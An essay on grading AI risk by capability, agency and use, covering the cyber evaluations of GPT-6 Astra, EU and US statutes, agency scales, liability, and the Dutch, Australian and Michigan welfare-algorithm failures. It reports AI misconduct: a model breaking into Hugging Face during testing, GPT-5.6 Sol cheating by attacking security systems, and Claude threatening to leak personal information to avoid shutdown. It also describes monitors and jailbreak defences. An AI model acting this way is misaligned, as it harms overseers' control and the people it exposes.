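OpenAI relied on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert assessments, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

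Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model under its release name, found a similar jump. On tests using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". These results are consistent with the rating, since a model can be dangerous without succeeding every time. But the definition refers to "many" systems without giving a number, so OpenAI had to judge for itself how much success was enough.

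Partly because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development well before release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyber abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives two reasons for the slowdown: the rating, and a recent incident in which a different OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI also describes new monitoring for Astra whenever the model uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated checks. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

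For release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and initially limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past its refusals, OpenAI also relies on separate classifiers and account monitoring.

OpenAI also had to guard against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A capability threshold triggered the work, but OpenAI also needed evidence about behaviour before it judged Astra safe to release.

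### The UK test of December 2026

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports a more realistic test. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in.

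GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but at this price an attacker could try again after a failed run.

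The conditions favoured the models in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours and shut it out. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is closer to what someone could do with stolen weights, or after getting past every safeguard. It does not describe what a member of the public could do with the released version.

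The test is still good evidence that OpenAI's grades reflect a real difference between the models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and Astra as Critical, and a government body using its own network also found a gap between them. The task also resembles the second part of the Critical definition, a complete attack on a well-protected target.

### Capability thresholds in law

The EU AI Act grades systems mainly by use, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models. A model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, a model that counted as advanced in 2024 could later fall below it without having become any safer. Anthropic's weapons threshold, by contrast, stays fixed as the field advances.

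Because regulators can't easily test every model, Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Training compute thus serves as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include:

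- the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and its number of registered end users.

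The EU's capability grade is less purely about capability than the 10^25 figure suggests, because it can also depend on a model's autonomy and tools (aspects of agency) and its number of users (part of the deployment context). Developers of models with systemic risk must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

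California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

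California lets each company choose its own thresholds, but can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including for breaking its own framework. The threat of a fine makes companies' voluntary promises more reliable, but also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. But developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

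Companies now have to run their own policies alongside these laws. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the legal compute thresholds. OpenAI published the latter in May 2026 to explain its compliance with the EU and California rules.

### The case for grading by capability

Grading an AI system by its intended purpose misses deliberate misuse, such as phishing, and misses even more if the model is stolen. Suppose a writing assistant meant for ordinary letters can also attack a company network. A thief who copies the weights gets that ability, can remove the safeguards, and is unlikely to follow the terms of service. A grade based on capability would reflect the worst that the thief, or a malicious customer, could do.

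Capability thresholds can also trigger safeguards earlier than use tiers can. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so they have to be protected before a theft. Astra also needed controls while it was still in training, when it had no customers and no declared use. The EU's use tiers would not have applied at that point, because the Act does not cover development work before a system reaches the market.

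Capability grading also suits harms that a single user can cause. A test can show whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, even if only one person in ten million wants to, which is too rare to appear in a list of typical uses. Capability grading is convenient for regulators because only a few developers build models with such abilities, while thousands of companies deploy them.

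The argument for grading by capability is strongest when the dangerous ability is scarce. If a criminal can get the same help from a freely available model, extra safeguards on another company's model achieve little. The argument also assumes that the model's ability limits the harm. This is plausible for making a novel pathogen, but not for sorting job applications, where a much weaker program can hurt people by doing the job badly.

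### What the thresholds leave out

The main objection to these policies is that they miss everyday harms. A model can give unfair advice about benefits, mislead customers or help an employer discriminate without coming near any capability threshold. More capable models may even cause less of some of these harms, if they make fewer mistakes.

Anthropic replies that its scaling policy is only one part of its approach to safety. It deliberately limits the policy to catastrophic risks and handles other concerns through research on societal effects and its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. OpenAI made a similar argument when it removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said that it would handle persuasion through other policies, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Goldman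 and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

This fairly answers the charge that the companies ignore such harms. Keeping a catastrophe policy short also makes sense, because staff who must check for every possible harm may check less carefully for the worst ones. But a company may ban discrimination in its usage policy without setting a threshold that requires it to measure discrimination before release or hold back a model that does badly. The usage policy also covers only that company's customers, and many of the programs that rank people for jobs or benefits do not use a frontier model.

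Companies can also move a harm from one kind of policy to the other as they see fit. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion unconvincing, and noted that the original Critical level for persuasion described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model would be too dangerous for ordinary terms of service to handle. OpenAI returned to the subject a year later. The framework it published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations includes harmful manipulation, one of four risks that signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must assess.

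## Grading by degree of agency

A company can turn a chatbot into an AI agent by connecting it to a few tools and feeding each result back into the model. The model does not change, so its capability grade stays the same, and the stated purpose may stay the same too. But the system can now do more before a person looks at the results. Three published scales are meant to measure this difference, and they differ more than their similar vocabulary suggests.

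### What the three scales count

The four characteristics that Chan and colleagues use (underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning) draw partly on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. For example, a homeowner (the principal) who hires a builder (the agent) doesn't explain how to lay bricks, the builder changes the house directly, and the job may take months. Delegation can go wrong because the two have different incentives and know different things.

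Chan and colleagues treat each characteristic as a matter of degree but set no levels or weights. Their account can describe a trend, but if one system plans further ahead and another acts more directly, an official could not use it to decide which belongs in the stricter grade.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do set levels, from 0 to 5, on four dimensions. Three of them are simple ladders:

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
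|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
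| 3 | Does most tasks alone; the principal helps with critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Several kinds of task, such as language, logic and creative work |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the exceptions | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most kinds of human cognitive task |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates goals of its own and interprets vague ones | Every kind of human cognitive task |

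The fourth dimension, efficacy, depends on how much a system can change in its environment and on how much that environment matters to people. A simulated environment is closed, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who read its output and act on it. In a physical environment it handles material objects without a human in between, and some of the results may be irreversible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cross the two factors in a matrix:

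| Environment | No impact (only observes) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The numbers follow a rule that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't state. Constrained impact is worth 1 point, intermediate impact 2 and comprehensive impact 3. A mediated environment adds 1 point and a physical one adds 2. A system that only observes scores 0 in every environment because it changes nothing.

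Because the points are added, a warehouse robot with a few fixed movements gets the same grade, E.3, as a program with complete control of a video game. This seems wrong as a guide to risk, since control over a world that somebody can reset should count for very little. Multiplying the impact by what is at stake would avoid the problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to avoid it by judgement instead. They give AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, only E.1 because it can't change the rules of the game. They present the matrix as a rough guide and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might be worth adding.

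The third scale comes from *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face. The scale grades a system by how much the model controls the program's flow, meaning which steps run and in what order. The examples on the right are from an imaginary shop that uses a model to deal with complaints.

| Level | Name | What the model controls | Example |
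|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple processor | Nothing; the program just displays the output | Drafts a reply for a clerk |
| 2 | Router | Which prepared path the program takes | Sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| 3 | Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs | Looks up the customer's order |
| 4 | Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Checks orders and issues refunds until the case is closed |
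| 5 | Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a script that changes the order database |

### Scoring a chatbot and a coding agent

A chatbot with no tools answers questions in a browser window. By contrast, a developer at a software company might give a coding agent a goal, such as repairing a payment page, and the agent edits files, runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again. The agent might also have a login to the company's live servers, with nobody approving its individual commands.

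The table uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for two similar systems, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The other entries are interpretations of the definitions, not published scores.

| Scale | Plain chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: underspecification | Some | High |
| Directness of impact | Low | High |
| Goal-directedness | Some | High |
| Long-term planning | Low | Fairly high |
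| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | 2 | 3 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 3 |
| Goal complexity | 3 | 4 |
| Generality | 3 | 3 |
| Mitchell and colleagues: control of program flow | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The coding agent ranks higher on all three scales, but by very different amounts. The two systems are at opposite ends of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place them one level apart on three dimensions and at the same level on the fourth.

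Much of the gap comes from how the scales rate the chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues give it the lowest level because its output never affects what the program does next. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it an efficacy of 2 because its answers can influence what people think and do. The lowest level looks too low if a user follows bad medical advice from a chatbot.

A better model can also score higher on one scale without moving up the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel limited ChatGPT-3.5's score for goal complexity because it lacked the "reasoning" that helps to break a hard request into parts. Current chatbots often have it, so a plain chatbot today might get a 4, although it still only writes text. Its level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale would not change. Goal complexity and generality therefore track capability quite closely, and a regulator who averaged all four dimensions would partly be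 grading by capability again.

If the developer has to approve each of the coding agent's commands before it runs, the agent's directness of impact and autonomy both fall sharply. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring agents' risk with examples from finance, would put the agent at the lowest of its five levels of autonomy. But Mitchell and colleagues' table has no entry for approval. Read literally, it leaves the agent at level 5, because the model still writes new code and the program still runs it. In their text, however, they count systems that keep some human control as only semi-autonomous.

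The scales also disagree when an agent's surroundings change. If the company confines the coding agent to a disposable copy of its servers, the agent is in something close to a simulated environment and its efficacy drops, but it again stays at level 5 on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, which is based on program flow. A Waymo self-driving car, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score at 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, presumably writes no new code on the road and would reach level 4 at most on that scale. Used alone, Mitchell and colleagues' scale would therefore rank an agent confined to a disposable copy above a car with passengers in it.

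Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix also has a gap, because none of its three environments fits an agent acting on a live server. The server is not a simulation, no human stands between it and the agent, and the agent moves no material object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude with tools an efficacy of 3 because it works mainly through people but can also act more directly through other software. An agent that could delete a hospital's records should surely score higher.

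Even the phrase "fully autonomous" has no settled meaning. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use a three-level scale from 1990. A first-level system achieves objectives that people set, a second-level system adapts to changes in its environment, and a third-level system develops its own objectives. They call a system "fully autonomous" only if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. The coding agent is not fully autonomous by this definition, because a developer chose its goal, but it is fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' table.

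The program-flow scale is useful to a regulator because an engineer can more or less read a system's level off its code. But it leaves out human checks and stakes, which probably matter most for harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include both, but their scheme produces a profile rather than a single grade. The Waymo car scores higher than Claude with tools on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, and the scheme doesn't include the weights someone would need to decide which of the two should face stricter duties.

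### Fewer chances to notice an error

The best argument for grading by agency concerns what people can still catch. The levels of autonomy in *Recursive Governance* show it clearly:

1. A person approves every action.
2. Actions go ahead after a set time unless a person intervenes.
3. A person reviews a log of actions once a day.
4. The system refers exceptions to a person, and nobody reviews routine actions.
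5. Nobody reviews individual actions.

At the first level, an error does harm only if the person misses it. At the second, a person who is away and doesn't respond has in effect approved the action. At the third, the person may still find the error, but only after it has had up to a day to spread. At the fourth, the person sees only what someone has defined as an exception, and the most damaging errors may look routine, which makes this level worse than it sounds. At the fifth, people learn of an error from its consequences.

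Longer tasks make the loss of these checks more serious. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in one step out of a hundred, and a job takes fifty steps. If nobody checks, the chance of at least one harmful error is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). If a person checks each step beforehand and catches nine errors in ten, the chance falls to about 5% (1 − 0.999^50). This calculation optimistically assumes that errors are independent and that the person stays alert through all fifty steps, but it still shows why adding a reviewer can make an otherwise unacceptable model acceptable.

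Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people caught the error only because they compared different warning systems. The case shows how much a single human check can matter when an error would be irreversible, though one near miss can't show how often such checks help.

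Engineers have graded systems by human involvement for decades, so regulators would have precedents to build on. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that firms build for their own use, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the levels of driving automation, which regulators and carmakers already use. The framework borrows the five user roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which treats autonomy as a design choice, and it asks for stricter controls at higher levels.

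### From a vending machine to loss of control

Agency is also relevant to both everyday failures and the worst ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted. But it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and ended the month at a loss. An improved version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Most shop managers would have stopped these decisions if they had seen them first.

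In a second Anthropic experiment, Claude had access to the emails of a simulated company and a broad instruction to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that managers planned to shut Claude down, and Claude threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Anthropic staged the situation, so the result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

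One failure was much more serious than the other, but the set-up was similar. Someone gave a model a loosely specified goal and the means to act on it, and let it choose the method. A list of uses would separate shopkeeping from corporate email, while a scale of agency at least puts both systems in the same part of the range and suggests the same first remedies: a narrower goal, fewer permissions, or a person who must approve actions before the system takes them.

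Between these extremes, Chan and colleagues worry about harms that build up slowly from many small decisions. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States, and they are concerned about recommender systems that learn to shift their users' preferences. They also argue that communities may lose the ability to govern themselves as they hand over more decisions. But the rent example is not a clear case of agency, because an algorithm that only suggested rents could have the same effect if enough landlords followed it, and the harm would then come from its scale.

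A further difficulty with grading the whole range by agency alone is that risk also depends on capability. The vending machine agent had a good deal of agency but did little damage, partly because it wasn't very good at its job and partly because a vending machine holds little of value. A system that could break into well-protected networks would be far more dangerous with the same permissions and lack of supervision. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they argue that both the likelihood and the severity of losing control over agents grow with the agents' capabilities.

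### The complaint about use tiers

In 2023, Chan and colleagues argued that nothing effectively regulated the development of agentic systems. The proposed EU AI Act sorted systems by the data they used and their deployment setting, while the UK regulated applications sector by sector. Chan and colleagues objected that neither approach covered the development of agentic systems, which might be dangerous in themselves and might also spread across many sectors at once.

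The complaint is now only partly right. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, whose definition mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but that they do not automatically count as high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk still depends largely on its intended purpose, which is hard to fix in advance when the agent can do many things. The Commission's draft guidelines on general-purpose systems would help.

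Many agents also run on the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU regulates separately. The voluntary code of practice for these models calls for developers to test them with tools and as parts of larger systems, and to assess the risk of losing control. So EU rules cover some agents because of how capable their underlying models are. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, a model's developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once another company has chosen the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings.

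The complaint still holds for the software company's coding agent. If its provider clearly limits it to ordinary software maintenance, it probably matches no use in Annex III. Its tier is then the same whether a developer approves every command or leaves it running unattended over the weekend. A rule based on agency would treat these two cases differently, but it would need an exception for agents on disposable machines to avoid burdening a great deal of harmless testing.

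Moving agents into the high-risk tier would also leave open how to judge their accuracy. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy makes sense only where there is a right answer to compare with. A credit-scoring model can be right or wrong about who repays a loan, but it is less clear what it would mean for an agent to run a shop accurately.

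### Capable AI without agency

If agency causes much of the danger, developers could try to build systems that know a great deal but pursue no goals. Bengio and colleagues propose this in a 2025 paper and suggest that the degree of agency can help tell a "dangerous competitor" from a "useful tool". They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. In their view, a system needs all three to threaten human control, so removing any one would prevent most such risks.

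The Scientist AI design keeps the intelligence, aims to remove the goals and narrows the affordances to one kind of output. One component proposes theories that explain the data, and the other uses them to estimate how probable an answer is. If asked whether a drug will shrink a tumour, the system would return a probability and the reasoning behind it, but would take no step towards testing or selling the drug.

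A later paper, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, works out the part that makes the predictions. It depends on three measures:

- The training data separates facts from claims. If an engineer wrote that a bridge was safe, the data records that the engineer wrote it, and the system must estimate separately whether the bridge is safe. The aim is to explain what people say without copying their motives.
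- Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. The system therefore gets no direct encouragement to steer events.
- Before releasing an answer, a separate layer uses the predictor to estimate the harm that the answer could cause. If the estimate is too high compared with staying silent, the layer withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among the predictors that training could produce, and nothing in training selects for them. The proof's usefulness depends on its assumptions, and the paper gives no finished method for an important step, separating facts from claims, though it lists what that step must achieve. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts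 but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by the nonprofit behind the work, calls the approach a fundamental shift in safe AI development. That seems premature for a design nobody has yet shown working at the scale of current models.

The Scientist AI proposal shows where a grade based on agency would fail, even if nobody ever builds the system. A Scientist AI would have very little agency, yet Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could use it to design biological weapons or write propaganda. The 2026 proof does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. Grading by agency alone would put such a system near the bottom of the scale, even though it would exceed a capability threshold.

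The low grade might not last, either. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps by accident. The user would write a program that repeatedly asked the AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carried out the answer and reported the result back. A competent programmer could write this loop quickly, and it would make the system an agent without changing the model. Graders therefore have to review a system's agency grade whenever it gains a tool, a loop or a new permission.

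Agency may also appear without anyone adding it, which Chan and colleagues call emergent agency. In one of their examples, language models became much better at reasoning in sequence, which helps with long tasks, when users added "let's think step by step" to a request. A regulator who looked only at a system's tools and permissions would miss a change like this.

### Does risk rise with autonomy?

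Mitchell and colleagues make the boldest claim about agency, that the risks to people increase as people cede more control to a system. They conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond set limits.

They reached this view by collecting statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research. They grouped the recurring benefits and harms under 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, and then reasoned about how increasing autonomy would affect each value. They didn't count incidents or compare the harm done by systems at different levels of autonomy, so the quality of their argument depends on their reasoning about each value.

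They judge that risk rises with autonomy for nine of the 14 values, and that more autonomy brings both risks and opportunities for the other five, including efficiency and equity. Seven values also carry some risk at every level, because the underlying model is already unreliable, biased or harmful to the environment. Low autonomy therefore does not mean low risk, since a plain chatbot can mislead people without controlling any part of a program.

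Security is one of the stronger cases. At the first four levels, the developers decide which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, stop it from communicating with outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent can write code that does what they had prevented, and may cause a breach that nobody foresaw. The argument is much weaker for human-likeness. Mitchell and colleagues mark its risks as rising with autonomy, but in their explanation they say only that the risks and benefits exist at all levels.

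Adewumi and colleagues make the claim sound firmer than it is by citing the paper as having "observed" that risks to people increase with autonomy. A reader could easily take that to mean someone measured the increase.

It would be difficult to measure how much autonomy adds to risk. Companies probably give the most freedom to systems that they trust or that have little to damage, so a simple count of incidents might show fewer serious harms at high levels of autonomy even if autonomy makes any given system more dangerous. A fair test would compare the same system on the same tasks with and without a human check. Until someone does this widely, the most believable claim is that removing a working check adds risk if everything else stays the same. That claim gives much less support to ranking an autonomous vending machine as riskier than a closely supervised system that decides who gets medical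 care.

Mitchell and colleagues also say they found no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents. This claim is hard to accept if the term covers every program at their fifth level, since Gardhouse and colleagues report that companies now widely use agents to produce software. It is more defensible for agents that can act outside the limits people have set, which is how Mitchell and colleagues define the term elsewhere in the paper.

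### Who is responsible for what an agent does

The critics who call AI agency a myth worry that the idea gives companies an excuse. If an agent deletes a customer database, the company can blame the agent. Talk of agency may then hide the roles of the managers who chose to deploy the system, the engineers who built it, and the often poorly paid workers who prepared its training data. The people who design autonomous systems are already far removed from the consequences, and a grade that describes software as an agent could distance them further.

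Chan and colleagues reply that humans stay responsible either way, and they compare AI systems to employees. An employee has agency, yet a court can hold the employer liable for negligent hiring when the employee causes harm. Companies and developers can likewise be held responsible for what their systems do. Chan and colleagues also want to look beyond individuals, at the economic incentives and company cultures that push developers to release systems early. They cite a survey about fictional robots in which respondents usually placed the moral responsibility on the developers, so the word "agent" may mislead people less than critics fear.

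The law on self-driving cars illustrates the reply. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman et al., 2025) describes the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. If a car runs a red light in self-driving mode, the company behind the self-driving system is criminally liable, not the person in the driver's seat. That person must still see to things like insurance and seat belts. More autonomy thus moves responsibility from one human party to another, not to the car.

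Soder and colleagues propose five similar levels for AI agents. Users would bear most of the liability for an agent that does narrow tasks under close supervision. As users' control shrinks, more of the liability would pass to the developers, including whoever supplied the software that connects the model to its tools. Under this scheme, a high agency grade makes it easier to identify who should pay, which is the opposite of what the critics fear.

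One weakness of the employer comparison is that negligence depends on what a careful person could have foreseen, and agents are hard to predict. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that responsibility depends largely on whether a provider identified foreseeable risks, took proportionate measures against them and kept those measures up to date. It also describes designing safeguards as "largely a matter of informed guesswork" when nobody knows how or where an agent will act. A company could then escape liability by showing that nobody expected its agent's behaviour.

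Soder and colleagues discuss strict liability, which would close this gap. Courts usually apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, and it makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if more care would not have prevented it. If lawmakers applied strict liability to systems with the highest levels of agency, a provider could not avoid liability by arguing that it could not have known what its agent would do.

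## Welfare algorithms: severe harm from systems with little agency

Liability that rises with agency would have made little difference to three of the best-documented cases of harm from government software. In the 2010s the Netherlands, Australia and the US state of Michigan all used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits, and all three wrongly pursued large numbers of people. None of the systems planned ahead or used tools to pursue a goal, which makes them hard cases for grading AI risk by agency.

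### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance, works out the exact entitlement later and reclaims any excess. From 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check before payment.

The national privacy regulator explained the model in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax authority trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Training produced a scorecard of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider, each worth a certain number of points. The model scored each month's applications from 0 to 1, and the 100 with the highest scores went to officials. (The tax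 authority also described the rule as everything above 0.8, topped up with the next highest.)

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Being a non-citizen raised the score, though never enough on its own to get an application selected. The tax authority dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The regulator found the use of the indicator unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data, as the Dutch magazine Computable reported.

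Most of the damage came after the system flagged a family, when payments stopped while an official examined the file. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare bill was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything a family had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled as a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, the tax authority automatically found deliberate intent or gross negligence, which barred the family from repaying in instalments. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Some families lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

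More than 69,000 parents applied for compensation, and officials had assessed them all by the end of 2025, according to a document of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000 and have received €40,400 on average. Eerste Kamer (2026), a Dutch senate paper, puts the total at over €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 recognised victims. More than 20,000 parents had also claimed for further damage by June 2026. The responsible minister aims to settle these claims by the end of 2027 and estimates that the original procedure would have taken another ten to twenty years (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

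Even the number of victims is disputed. The newspaper NRC reported in 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they weren't due. The minister rejects this claim because it relies on postal records, which show only that the tax authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. In any case, we can't calculate the model's error rate from the number of victims, because the compensation covers harm from every part of the enforcement system.

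### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used no machine learning. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records, going back to 2010–11. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the official inquiry, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". This method spreads a person's income for a period evenly across that period, regardless of when they earned it.

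Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits with no other income for the second half. Averaging spreads those earnings over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits and to owe money. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the inquiry, points out that averaging suits people with stable earnings but fails for many people without standard full-time hours.

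Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from the office of the Prime Minister of Australia, refers to more than 500,000 victims, so the count depends on who is considered a victim.

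The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and a settlement worth A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded that the government also reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. Because it cancelled the debts as a class, nobody established what each person owed. Some people had probably been overpaid, but the government could not identify them by averaging their incomes.

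### MiDAS

Michigan's MiDAS system checked unemployment insurance claims for fraud and could find a claimant guilty without staff looking at the case. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. When the state reviewed some of them, 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

A later review found a lower rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had re-examined 14,454 of 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. Either rate would be shocking for accusations of fraud, but neither is an error rate for the whole system, because the two reviews evidently covered different cases.

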